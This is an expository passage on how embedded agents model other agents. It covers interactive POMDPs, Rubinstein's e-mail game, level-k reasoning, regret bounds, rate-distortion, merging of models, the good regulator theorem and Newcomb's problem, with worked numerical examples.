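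Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, add models of the other agent to the things the agent is uncertain about. They call the result an interactive POMDP. Let S be the set of states of the physical world, Mₗ the set of models of the other agent up to level *l*, and Δ "all probability distributions over", as before. An agent's belief is then a member of

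- Δ(S) at level 0,
- Δ(S × M₀) at level 1,
- Δ(S × Mₗ₋₁) at level *l*.

A model of a rational agent contains the agent's belief, what it can do and see, and what it wants. M₀ also includes cruder models that don't involve beliefs, such as "each act is equally likely". Unlike in Mertens and Zamir's universal type space, each level here refers only to lower ones, so the definition ends.

Updating such a belief means working out how the other agent has updated his. Suppose Ann is modelling Bob. She goes through every combination of a physical state and a model of Bob that she considers possible. For each one, she predicts what Bob did, how the world changed as a result and how likely that made her own observation. She then works out what Bob might have observed and how his model would have changed. Her new probability for state *s′* and model *m′* is proportional to

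Σ b(s, m) · P(a_B | m) · T(s′ | s, a) · O_A(o_A | s′, a) · O_B(o_B | s′, a).

Here *b* is Ann's old belief, *a_B* is Bob's act, *a* is the pair of acts, T is the chance of the physical change, and O_A and O_B are the chances of the two agents' observations. The sum covers every combination in which Bob's act and observation turn *m* into *m′*. If *m* includes Bob's beliefs about Ann, finding *m′* requires the same calculation one level down, and so on to level 0.

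Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The payoff is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening for a growl. The growl comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. In the two-player version, each player hears their own growls, as well as creaks that indicate fairly reliably whether the other has opened a door. Whenever either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side.

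Suppose Ann is at level 1 and models Bob only as a level-0 player who ignores her and looks one turn ahead. He opens a door once he is at least 90% sure where the tiger is, because at 90% the expected payoff from opening, 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, equals the payoff from listening. Both start with no idea where the tiger is, so both listen. Ann hears a growl on the left and is 85% sure the tiger is there. Bob has also heard a growl, and the chance that he heard it on the left is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5%. Neither is sure enough to open a door, so both listen again.

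Ann hears another growl on the left, which makes her 97% sure the tiger is there. She can also work out that there is a 74.5% chance that Bob's two growls came from the same side. If they did, he is 97% sure too and will open a door next turn. So if Ann listens a third time, the tiger will probably move, and everything she has heard so far will be worthless. An ordinary POMDP agent could only assume a fixed chance of this each turn, which is 20% in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example, and would not notice that Bob was about to act.

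Such foresight takes a lot of computation. If each agent considers up to *M* models at every level, solving a level-*l* problem means solving on the order of *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs. With 10 models per level, that is 10 POMDPs at depth one, 100 at depth two and 10,000 at depth four. If each takes a second to solve, depth four takes almost three hours and depth eight more than three years. If Ann had to model two other people instead of one, with ten models of each, depth four would involve 160,000 POMDPs. She can avoid much of this work by merging models that lead to the same behaviour, as described in the next section.

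Each POMDP can also be very hard to solve. For a finite number of turns, the whole problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. For an endless future it is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. Both results already hold for a single agent, so they don't come from the nesting. With infinitely nested beliefs, however, even the update after one observation is generally computable only in the limit.

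An agent can model another agent without nesting. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) lists recursive reasoning as one of seven main modelling methods. Other methods predict an agent's behaviour from how often it has chosen each act, or from the goals it seems to be pursuing. These methods can be difficult too. Even if the other agent is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, finding a machine that matches its observed behaviour is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known.

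### Manheim's dilemma

Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling (2008), in *Multi-Agent Filtering with Infinitely Nested Beliefs*, show that a finite record can represent infinitely nested beliefs if every agent knows every other agent's decision rule. Their program keeps a list of what might have happened so far and what each agent might have seen. It can work out any agent's beliefs at any depth from this list, and does so only when they are needed. In the worst case the list grows exponentially with time because each turn multiplies the possible histories; depth alone doesn't cause the growth. In several of their test problems the list stays the same size, because the program can drop impossible histories, merge those that lead to the same beliefs, and start afresh whenever everyone's beliefs about the state are bound to agree.

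In one version of the tiger game, one agent can hear the tiger but not open doors, and the other can open doors but not hear the tiger. Once the listener is more than 80% sure which door the tiger is behind, it signals that door, left or right, and the opener opens the other one. The opener can interpret the signal only because it knows the listener's rule. Two people haggling over a house haven't agreed on a rule, so each may have to consider many rules that the other could be following.

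David Manheim, who writes about failures that arise when several agents optimise at once, argues that to keep its models of other agents manageable, an agent needs either a mutually consistent view of how everyone reacts to everyone else's reactions or a simplification that stops it being an ideal Bayesian. His main example is poker. In two-player Texas Hold'em, when a player has seen only her own two cards, her opponent could hold any of 1,225 hands. If he raises, she has to weigh the chance that he has a strong hand against the chance that he is bluffing. That depends on how he expects her to respond, which depends on what he thinks she holds. The possibilities are finite, but there are far too many to go through, especially with more than two players.

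In *Multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, Manheim criticizes game theory for avoiding the problem by assuming that players are rational Bayesians who know each other's objectives. A reader replies that these assumptions are often good enough, since fishing fleets can ruin a fishery even if every captain knows exactly what overfishing will do. The example is sound, but it works because the captains' incentives are so simple that none of them has to consider what the others are thinking.

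The consistent view in Manheim's dilemma is a fixed point of the kind that Harsanyi's types or a shared oracle provide. The other option, truncation, gives up ideal Bayesian reasoning. A cognitive-hierarchy player gives zero probability to meeting anyone at her own level. If two level-2 players meet, each is wrongly certain that the other is not at level 2, and Bayes' rule can't correct them because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Their beliefs may therefore lack the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept that their agents may likewise fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. Such an opponent can also exploit them, as a later section explains.

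### The e-mail game

Truncation would be easy to defend if distant levels never mattered much, as in the two-thirds game. Ariel Rubinstein found a game in which they do. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), Ann and Bob each choose between A and B, and the better choice depends on which of two situations they are in. These payoffs fit his conditions:

| Situation | Both choose A | Both choose B | Only one chooses B |
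|---|---|---|---|
| a | $100 each | $0 each | That player loses $200, the other gets $0 |
| b | $0 each | $100 each | That player loses $200, the other gets $0 |

Ann and Bob are in situation a with a probability of 60%, and otherwise in situation b. Only Ann learns which. If it is b, her computer sends Bob's computer an e-mail. His computer automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Ann and Bob then each see how many messages their own computer sent, and choose what to do without talking.

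On average, the computers send 100 messages in situation b. Each message that arrives adds a level of knowledge. When the first arrives, Bob knows that the situation is b. When his confirmation arrives, Ann knows that he knows, and when hers arrives, he knows that she knows that he knows. If the situation were common knowledge, meaning that this series never ended, they could both choose B and get $100 each. It seems obvious that they should also choose B after fifty confirmations.

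Rubinstein proved that they won't if they are fully rational. He assumes only that they are in equilibrium and that Ann chooses A in situation a, where it is plainly the better choice. The proof goes up one message at a time:

- **Bob has sent nothing.** Either it is a, or it is b and Ann's first message got lost. These have probabilities of 60% and 0.4%, so he is 99.3% sure that it is a, where Ann chooses A. He chooses A too.
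- **Ann has sent one message.** Either it got lost, with a probability of 1%, or it arrived and Bob's reply got lost, with a probability of 0.99 × 1% = 0.99%. There is thus a 50.25% chance that Bob has sent nothing and will choose A. Choosing B would bring her at most 0.4975 × $100 − 0.5025 × $200, an expected loss of about $51. She chooses A, which costs nothing.
- **Bob has sent one message.** Either his reply got lost, or it arrived and Ann's next message got lost. The odds are the same as before, so it is slightly more likely that Ann has sent only one message. He has just worked out that she would then choose A, so he chooses A.

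The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. After fifty, Ann still thinks her last one probably didn't arrive, and she knows that in that case Bob would choose A. Making the e-mail more reliable doesn't help. If only one message in a million got lost, Ann and Bob would exchange far more confirmations, but whoever was waiting for the next one would still think it slightly more likely that their own message had got lost than that the reply had.

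This is a serious objection to truncation. Suppose an agent keeps a model of depth fifty. After enough confirmations, the model is the same as it would be if b were common knowledge, because the two cases differ only at deeper levels. But fully rational players can choose B under common knowledge and must choose A after any number of e-mails. The model therefore omits the one thing that determines the right choice. A deeper model fails in the same way after a longer exchange, so no finite depth is enough.

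Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz generalized the e-mail game's result in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007). An act is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the others will do, where their acts are also best replies to some beliefs, and so on without end. Weinstein and Yildiz show that for any player with several rationalizable acts, and any one of those acts, there is another possible player for whom that act is the only rationalizable one, and whose beliefs are as close as you like to the first player's up to any chosen level of nesting. Their proof requires a set of possible payoffs rich enough that every act could turn out to be the best whatever the others do.

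In the house sale, if standing firm and giving way are both rationalizable for the buyer, her beliefs beyond the fiftieth level could determine which she does. But the theorem covers only acts that were rationalizable to begin with. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, only defection is rationalizable, so a level-1 player already defects and deeper levels don't change the choice. The objection applies to games where several reasonable acts remain after the bad ones have been ruled out, which is often the case in bargaining.

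### Near-common knowledge and shallow opponents

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet reply that many confirmations approximate common knowledge poorly. In *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989), they define common *p*-belief. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does so, and so on at every level. Common knowledge is close to the case where *p* is 1.

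The e-mails never make situation b common *p*-belief for any *p* above 49.75%. When Ann has sent one message, she assigns only a 49.75% probability to Bob having received it, and the same doubt recurs at the end of every longer exchange. After a long exchange, the players are certain about many levels but very unsure about the next one.

Suppose instead that a loudspeaker makes one announcement in situation b, which Ann and Bob each have a 99% chance of hearing, independently, and that neither has any other way of telling which situation they are in. Whoever hears it knows that it is b and is 99% sure that the other heard it too. If both hear it, b is common 99%-belief. If both choose B whenever they hear the announcement, whoever hears it has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $200 = $97. One unreliable announcement can therefore get them to coordinate on B, which a hundred confirmations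 could not. Monderer and Samet prove more generally that if *p* is close enough to 1, players can do nearly what they would do in an equilibrium under common knowledge, and nobody can gain much by deviating.

The belief also takes up little memory, because every level is the same: "I heard it, and the other probably did, and so would reason as I do." This is a loop, like the buyer's two entries about the seller, so Monderer and Samet's reply supports keeping the model small more than it supports limiting it to a few levels. An agent can record the announcement as a public event and stop there without losing anything, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a private message and count levels.

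A different reply is that Rubinstein's players are unlike anyone that an embedded agent will meet. They reason to unlimited depth and know this about each other. Suppose instead that a level-0 player chooses B whenever they know that it is b. A level-1 Ann who has sent one message still chooses A, because Bob probably hasn't received it. Once she has sent two, she knows that he got the first, so she chooses B. Working upwards in the same way gives the number of messages that each player must have sent before choosing B:

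| Level | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |

Two level-2 players both choose B if the first three messages arrive, which happens 97% of the time in situation b. They then get $100 each, while Rubinstein's perfectly rational players get nothing. In about 1% of cases, Ann chooses B alone and loses $200, but this expected loss is small compared with the expected gain. Once Ann has sent three messages, reasoning at greater depth would not change her choice against a level-2 Bob.

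Tomasz Strzalecki's *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014) shows more generally that if players reason to a limited depth, beliefs at sufficiently distant levels don't affect what they do. Aviad Heifetz and Willemien Kets's *Robust Multiplicity with a Grain of Naiveté* (2018) weakens Weinstein and Yildiz's assumption that everyone reasons to infinite depth and knows that everyone else does. A slight suspicion that someone might reason only to a finite depth, or that someone might suspect this, is enough to leave several acts rationalizable, even after small changes in the players' beliefs.

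The two level-2 players did well partly because of the assumption about level-0 players. If level-0 players choose at random instead, as Camerer and colleagues assume, a level-1 player's expected payoff from B in situation b is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $200 = −$50. She therefore chooses A, and so do players at every higher level, however many e-mails arrive. In the two-thirds game, the error from a wrong assumption about level 0 shrinks by a third at each level, but here the assumption determines the choice at every level. An agent that truncates its model of Bob therefore needs to know how Bob behaves when he isn't thinking about anyone else, and it can learn this only by watching Bob or people like him.

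## What marginals leave out, and how much precision a decision needs

Truncation limits how deeply an agent models others, but not how many others it has to model. Suppose ten agents each have four possible acts. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of acts, so a joint distribution needs 1,048,575 numbers, since the last probability follows from the rest. The marginal distributions need three numbers per agent, or 30 in total. An eleventh agent would add three numbers to the marginals, but would take the joint distribution past four million.

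Marginals are so much smaller because they leave out every correlation. An agent that keeps only marginals usually fills the gap by assuming that the others act independently, and multiplies their probabilities. For two variables *X* and *Y*, we can measure exactly what this assumption loses. In a code designed for the true joint distribution, the outcome (x, y) takes −log₂ P(x, y) bits. In a code designed for independent variables, it takes −log₂ P(x)P(y). The average difference is

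Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y) = I(X;Y),

which is the mutual information. For the glued coins it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and for the loose ones it is zero.

An agent could compromise by storing a joint distribution for every pair of agents. For ten agents with four acts each, this takes 435 numbers, but it can still leave out dependence among three or more agents. Suppose two members of a committee vote at random, and a third always votes so that the number of "yes" votes is even. Any two of the votes are independent, but together they determine the third, so the pairwise distributions leave out one bit of information.

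### Two lanes with the same marginals

A driver has to decide whether to set out for a bridge with two lanes, each of which is blocked half the time. Going pays 1 if at least one lane is free and −2 if both are blocked. Staying at home pays 0. If *q* is the chance that both lanes are blocked, going is worth

(1 − q) − 2q = 1 − 3q,

so she should go if *q* is below 1/3. The marginals allow any value of *q* from 0 to 1/2, depending on why the lanes are blocked:

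| Cause | q | Value of going | Best act | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate breakdowns | 1/4 | 1/4 | Go | 0 bits |
| Snow, which blocks both lanes or neither | 1/2 | −1/2 | Stay | 1 bit |
| A repair crew, which always closes exactly one lane | 0 | 1 | Go | 1 bit |

A driver who assumes independence goes in all three cases, and when snow is the cause she loses 1/2 per trip on average. She can't discover her mistake by keeping a separate tally for each lane, because both tallies stay close to half however long she keeps them. She also needs to count the days when both lanes are blocked.

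Mutual information is a poor guide to how much she loses by ignoring the correlation. The marginals leave out one bit in both the snow and repair crew cases, but only the snow changes the best act. A much weaker correlation can also change it. At the threshold, where *q* is 1/3, the two lanes share only 0.08 bits. If *q* is slightly higher, going is a small mistake, which at 0.35 loses her an average of 0.05 per trip.

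To choose correctly, the driver needs only one bit about *q*, whether it is below 1/3. Suppose she thinks snow and the repair crew are equally likely causes. Going is then worth (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4 to her. If she can find out the cause before she decides, she goes only when it is the crew, which is worth 1/2 on average. The bit is therefore worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per trip.

The marginals are correct in all three cases, and the error comes from assuming independence. A more careful driver could treat the marginals as an incomplete model of the kind Kosoy proposes, in which *q* could be anything from 0 to 1/2. To minimise her worst-case regret, she would go with probability 2/3, and would then lose at most 1/3 on average compared with someone who knew *q*. If she maximised her worst-case payoff instead, she would stay at home.

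The same calculation applies when other agents replace the lanes. Two sellers who decide separately are like the breakdowns, while two copies of one negotiating program may accept or refuse together, as in the snow example. Newcomb's problem depends on a similar correlation between an agent's choice and a prediction of it. A later section covers a decision theory that deliberately discards some correlations.

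### How wrong a model can safely be

An error in *q* doesn't change the driver's choice unless it moves *q* across 1/3. A guarantee that covers any decision needs a more general measure of error, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and that for every act, the agent's model of the outcomes is within a distance δ of the truth. Then the act that is best according to the model has an expected payoff at most 2δ below that of the truly best act.

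Let U(a) be the true expected payoff of act *a*, and V(a) the one the model gives. The outcomes that the model underrates have a combined probability at most δ higher than the model assigns them, and none of them pays more than 1, so U(a) is at most V(a) + δ. The same reasoning in the other direction shows that V(a) is at most U(a) + δ. If *b* is the act that is really best and *c* is the one the agent chooses because it looks best, then

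U(b) ≤ V(b) + δ ≤ V(c) + δ ≤ U(c) + 2δ.

The agent can lose the full 2δ. Suppose two acts each seem to have a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 1, but one really has a 60% chance and the other 40%. Here δ is 0.1, and an agent that picks the worse act loses 0.2 in expected value.

In the bridge example, the payoffs range from −2 to 1, so the bound must be multiplied by three. Only one error counts, because the driver knows exactly what staying at home is worth. If she assumes independence when snow is the cause, her estimate of *q* is wrong by 1/4, so her regret can be at most 0.75, and it is actually 0.5.

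If the model's best act leads every other by more than 2δ, it really is the best act and the regret is zero. In the buyer's earlier choice, offering $18,000 gains her $2,000 for sure, while offering $16,000 gains her $4,000 if the seller accepts. The lower offer is better when *p*, the chance that he would accept it, is above 1/2. If she puts *p* at 0.8, she can be wrong by almost 0.3 and still choose correctly. The seller's whole memory, including what he thinks she thinks of him, affects this choice only by putting *p* above or below 1/2.

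The bound depends on how well a model predicts, not on its depth. In the e-mail game, a model of depth fifty might predict that Bob will certainly choose B even though he is certain to choose A, so δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A model of depth zero perfectly predicts a seller who accepts anything above $15,000.

Small errors can still lose a lot of money when the stakes are large. If the payoffs range over $1,000,000, a δ of 0.001 allows a regret of $2,000. Errors also add up over time. If each step of a model is wrong by up to 0.01, its predictions for a 50-step sequence can be wrong by up to 0.5. With payoffs scaled to a range of 1, the bound on regret for the whole sequence is then 1, the largest possible loss. The condition also has to hold for acts that the agent has never tried. The two players with fixed routines in matching pennies didn't meet it for those acts, even though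 they predicted each other perfectly.

### The fewest bits for a choice

Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory asks how few bits a description can use if it is allowed a limited amount of error. An agent can use regret as the measure of error. Let *S* be what the agent wants to know about, and let *M* be its description of *S*. The fewest bits that keep the average regret at or below *D* are

R(D) = the minimum of I(S;M) over all descriptions whose average regret is at most D.

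With no information, the driver who thinks snow and the repair crew are equally likely always goes, and her average regret is 1/4. One bit per trip reduces it to zero. If the cause varies independently from trip to trip, she needs only about 0.28 bits per trip to halve it to 1/8. She can't receive a fraction of a bit about a single trip, but one message about a long series of trips can average 0.28 bits per trip. With the best such message, most of her mistakes are going when there is snow, which causes half as much regret as staying at home when the crew has left a lane open.

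For a single decision with *k* possible acts, log₂ *k* bits are always enough to avoid regret, because they can specify the best act. The buyer who has to say yes or no to a final offer needs at most one bit about the seller, however complicated he is. But that bit is the result of the modelling, and working out which act is best may take far more memory and time than storing the answer.

One bit also stops being enough when the decision changes. Suppose being caught with both lanes blocked has a payoff of −9 instead of −2. Going is now worth 1 − 10*q*, so the driver has to know whether *q* is below 1/10, and she can't work that out from a record that *q* is below 1/3. If the stakes vary from day to day, she is better off storing *q* itself. Five bits can record which of 32 equal parts of the range from 0 to 1/2 contains *q*. If she uses the midpoint of that part, she is wrong by at most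 1/128, which lowers her expected payoff by less than 0.03 per trip at the original stakes and less than 0.08 at the higher ones. Each further bit halves these limits.

Being precise about one number therefore takes little memory. An agent needs a large model when it has to make many decisions that depend on different things. If it might have to bet on any switch in another agent's memory, it would need to know all of them, which takes as much memory as a lossless model.

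John Wentworth has proposed treating the main problems of embedded agency as problems of abstraction, which he defines as discarding information about a system while keeping the ability to predict some aspects of it reliably. An embedded agent has to discard information anyway, so he asks how to build the smallest description that still answers a given class of questions. Rate–distortion with regret as the distortion measure is a special case in which the only question is which action to take.

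Wentworth would first develop the theory for descriptions that don't refer to themselves, and he expects it to suggest the right rules for those that do. Demski replied that self-reference provides useful constraints from the start, and that a theory of agents should include how they learn over time. Traffic apps show why the order might matter. An app that sends every driver to the free lane fills that lane, so its map becomes wrong because people use it. Wentworth suggests that the app could randomise its recommendations until they reach an equilibrium. But that equilibrium is also a fixed point, so a smaller model doesn't remove the need to find one.

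### Merging models of other agents

When Ann planned her moves in the tiger game, she had to track many possible models of Bob. She can merge two of them if they are behaviourally equivalent, meaning they lead to the same behaviour. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, credit the first use of this idea in interactive POMDPs to Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006). Zeng and Doshi prove that Ann can keep one model from each group of equivalent models, give it the group's combined probability, and still arrive at the same plan. The proof assumes that the models differ only in what Bob believes, and that Ann already knows what he wants and what he can do and observe. Merging works because Bob's thoughts affect Ann only through what he does. By the same logic, if a level-5 Bob and a level-0 Bob would always do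 the same things, Ann can keep the level-0 model and drop the nested one.

Bob's belief that the tiger is on the left could be any probability from 0% to 100%, so there are infinitely many possible models of him. If he looks only one turn ahead and Ann cares only about his next action, these models fall into three groups. He opens the left door if his belief is at most 10%, opens the right door if it is at least 90%, and otherwise listens.

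If Ann is looking two turns ahead, she has to split the middle group. A Bob who starts at 50% listens, and a growl on the left raises his belief to 85%, so he listens again. A Bob who starts at 80% also listens first, but the same growl raises his belief to 96%, and he opens the door on the right. These two models prescribe the same act now but are not behaviourally equivalent. Zeng and Doshi also describe a coarser method that merges them. It never needs more groups than Bob has acts, but Ann then has to estimate how likely each group is to turn into another, and her plan is generally only approximately right.

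Merging matters more as time passes. Bob can make six different observations in a turn, since a growl can come from either side and a creak from the left, the right or neither. One model of him can become six after one turn and 46,656 after six. Zeng and Doshi avoid most of this growth by updating a model only if the result would behave differently from the models they already have.

However, Ann has to solve all of the initial models to find out exactly which ones are equivalent, so the method saves only memory and later work. Zeng and Doshi reduce the initial work by solving only some of the models and treating others with similar beliefs as equivalent, which can introduce errors. In their experiments, this was about ten times as fast as an earlier clustering method, with a comparable loss in plan quality.

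Even models that behave differently may not be worth telling apart. Conroy, Zeng and colleagues have questioned whether the set left after merging equivalent models is minimal, and an earlier simulation shows how much smaller the set can get. *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) simulates a school bully who decides whether to pick on another student while a third student looks on and a teacher may punish any of them. The bully doesn't know how much weight the teacher gives to each student's welfare. If the three weights add up to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible teachers.

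Each teacher chooses from 2,401 punishment policies, but most make no sense for any teacher. For example, no teacher would punish the bully for behaving well and let him off for behaving badly. Pynadath and Marsella also varied the bully's goals in 66 ways and found that the teachers used only eight policies across all 4,356 pairings. After they merged teachers who behave the same way, each type of bully had only four or five kinds of teacher to consider.

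They then merged teachers whose differences don't matter to the bully. When the teacher is really *m*, the bully's regret is what he gets by preparing for *m* minus what he gets by preparing for another possible teacher, *m′*. If his regret is zero or less, he doesn't need to consider *m* separately. Suppose one teacher would punish the onlooker for laughing and another wouldn't. If the onlooker laughs either way, the bully has no reason to tell them apart. Merging left between two and four teachers for each type of bully. Naming one of four teachers takes two bits, compared with about six for one of 66.

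The last step allows some regret. If the bully accepts a loss of up to 10% of his expected payoff, seven of the 66 bully types need only one model of the teacher, so they can ignore what kind of teacher she is. One type still needs four models at a 25% loss, and 14 types need at least two even at a 100% loss, because the wrong model can leave them with a negative payoff. This threshold works like *D* in rate–distortion, except that it limits the loss from each possible mistake instead of the average loss.

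These numbers come from one small simulation with hand-built agents, and Pynadath and Marsella don't expect them to carry over to other settings. But the model a bully needs probably depends on his goals in other settings too. A bully who cares only about hurting his victim can ignore whether he will be punished himself, but he still needs to know whether the teacher will punish the onlooker, because he wants the onlooker to laugh. So a model that is minimal for one agent may be useless to another who faces the same people.

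### Thermostats and doorstops

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a well-known claim in cybernetics that seems to contradict all this. They argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. If this is true of any agent that keeps something under control, an agent surrounded by complicated agents might have to be just as complicated. But Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". They prove a theorem that covers all good regulators, but it relies on a much weaker idea of what it takes to have a model.

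Their agent has internal states, an update rule and an output rule, much like the one that Lewandowski and colleagues define. It succeeds as long as the agent and its environment together stay within a set of good combinations, *G*. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set *R* of combinations inside *G* that the whole system never leaves once it is in it. For each internal state *x*, let

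ψ(x) = all the environment states y for which (x, y) is in R.

An outside observer can then say that an agent in state *x* "believes" that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). The theorem shows that these beliefs always change consistently. After each act and observation, the new set includes every environment state that a careful reasoner would still consider possible. It may also include others, because the agent is allowed to forget.

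A thermostat with two states, on and off, has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one when it is off. The thermostat switches off when the temperature rises to 24 and on when it falls to 20. If *R* includes only the combinations that occur in this cycle, the observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is between 20 and 23 degrees when it is on, and between 21 and 24 when it is off. The thermostat has a model in the sense of Virgo and colleagues, but that model has only one bit of memory and contains nothing about the weather or the people in the room.

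Their own example, a doorstop, is even simpler. It has one state and succeeds by staying where it is. The theorem assigns it a single, unchanging belief. At the other extreme, they describe a detective who eliminates suspects as evidence comes in, and whose beliefs must change in complicated ways for the investigation to succeed. Both count as having a model, so the theorem can't show that an agent needs a rich one to act well. How rich a model it needs depends on how closely its success is tied to things it has to find out.

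The beliefs also depend on what the observer counts as success and which set *R* they choose, so the same thermostat could have different beliefs under a different choice. The theorem also defines success more narrowly than the rest of this section does, since the system either stays within *G* forever or fails. It covers deterministic environments, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random ones is not straightforward. Even so, the doorstop is a counterexample to any general claim that successful agents must represent their surroundings in detail.

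### Deciding how much to model

All these methods assume that something has already determined how much detail is worth having. But choosing a level of detail is itself a decision, and to make it well, the agent would have to decide how much effort to put into it, then how much effort to put into that second decision, and so on. An agent that avoided the regress of modelling others could still get stuck in this second regress.

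Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, addresses the problem directly. Suppose an agent can choose either $100 or a prize that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. The agent knows the rule and the number, but not whether the number is prime. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the number isn't prime, the prize is worth $120 on average. If it could check first, it would expect 0.6 × $200 + 0.4 × $100 = $160, so the check is worth up to $40.

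Each new option the agent has for reducing its uncertainty brings more uncertainty. The agent may not know how much effort the check will take or whether its calculator can handle the number. It could look for a better algorithm, but it may not know whether that is worth the effort.

Lipman looks for a fixed point. If *O* is a set of options, let U(O) be everything the agent is uncertain about when it considers them, and let D(U(O)) be its acts together with all the procedures it could use to reduce that uncertainty before acting. He proves that there is a set for which

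O = D(U(O)).

This set covers every way the agent can think further, including thinking about how to think. There is no higher level left to consult, so the agent takes the option that seems best to it. Lipman argues that this is the only sensible assumption, because it would be hard to explain why anyone would choose something else.

Lipman points out that the construction resembles Mertens and Zamir's universal type space, but it may need more levels to complete. A procedure could use one computation from each of the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and would then belong to none of them, so Lipman continues past the finite levels to transfinite ones. He also shows that the finite levels are enough if procedures have a limited number of steps, each computation has finitely many possible results, and each computation draws on a limited number of the levels of uncertainty. These conditions look restrictive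 for an ideal reasoner but natural for an embedded agent, which has finite memory and a deadline.

Lipman's answer is less helpful to the agent. The theorist goes through the levels to describe the agent, while the agent only acts on how its options seem to it. The proof shows that the fixed point exists, but not how to construct it for a given problem. Lipman also takes the agent's impressions as given, and they may be badly wrong. Someone who is sure that a 500-digit number is prime because it ends in 7 will choose what seems best and may lose $100. Lipman has shown that we can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing its best available way of deciding, but not that the agent decides well.

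The proof also has to limit how much any one computation can reveal. Without such a limit there would be no fixed point, because the procedures would always outnumber the possibilities the agent was uncertain about. Even with the limit, no procedure can resolve all the uncertainty about itself, so an agent that studies how it decides will still have some uncertainty about the method it uses to study this.

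In practice, the agent can use regret as a simpler way to decide when to stop deliberating. The driver who thinks snow and the repair crew are equally likely can gain at most 1/4 by finding out which it is. Working out whether to find out can't gain her more than that, and neither can any higher level of deliberation, because each level helps only by improving the same choice. If even a moment's thought would lower her payoff by more than 1/4, she should go without deliberating at any level. If it would lower her payoff by less, her total loss from thinking at all levels should be at most 1/4.

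That limit is only as accurate as the beliefs she calculates it from. If snow is in fact the only thing that blocks the bridge, finding this out would save her 1/2 per trip, twice the most she thought it could save.

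## Predictors and copies: when a shallow model is enough

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor's accuracy can matter more than everything else about it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous in a 1969 paper. One box contains $1,000, and a second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the second box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the second box if it expected the agent to one-box, and has left that box empty otherwise. In *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, Aaronson describes a predictor that has played hundreds of times and has never been wrong.

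Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whatever the agent chooses. The evidential calculation uses the probability of a full box given each act:

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better when *p* is above 0.5005. At 99% accuracy, it brings $990,000 on average and two-boxing brings $11,000.

If the agent is equally likely to choose either act and the prediction is correct with probability *p*, the mutual information between the choice and the prediction is 1 − H(*p*), where H(*p*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. That is about 0.92 bits at 99% accuracy and 0.0000007 bits at 50.05%. Less than a millionth of a bit can change which act is best because one prize is a thousand times as big as the other.

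Such a weak correlation takes little memory to store but a long time to discover. If a predictor is right 50.05% of the time, it takes about 1.4 million games on average to gather one bit of evidence, which is only enough to double the odds that it is doing better than guessing.

A predictor's good record can also be misleading. Suppose a predictor fills the box for everyone, and 90% of players one-box. It is right 90% of the time, but two-boxers find the million too. One-boxers get more money on average only if their chance of finding the box full is more than 0.001 higher than two-boxers' chance, and here the chances are equal.

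An agent that keeps only marginals has a single probability, *q*, that the box is full. It values one-boxing at *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing looks better by $1,000 whatever *q* is, so a more precise estimate of *q* would not change its choice. The agent resembles the driver who kept a separate tally for each lane of the bridge. Nobody would defend her for ignoring the snow, but many philosophers think that the agent in Newcomb's problem should ignore the correlation.

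### Should the correlation count?

Under causal decision theory, which counts only an act's effects, the agent uses the same *q* for both acts, because taking one box doesn't put money in it. A friend who could see into the second box and wanted the agent to leave with as much money as possible would hope that the agent took both boxes, whether the second was full or empty.

An obvious objection to two-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts this but still thinks two-boxing is rational. In a version with transparent boxes, he writes, taking both guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, though most people who take both leave with only $1,000. On this view, the predictor rewards irrational people, and a rational person who finds an empty box has been unlucky but has made no mistake.

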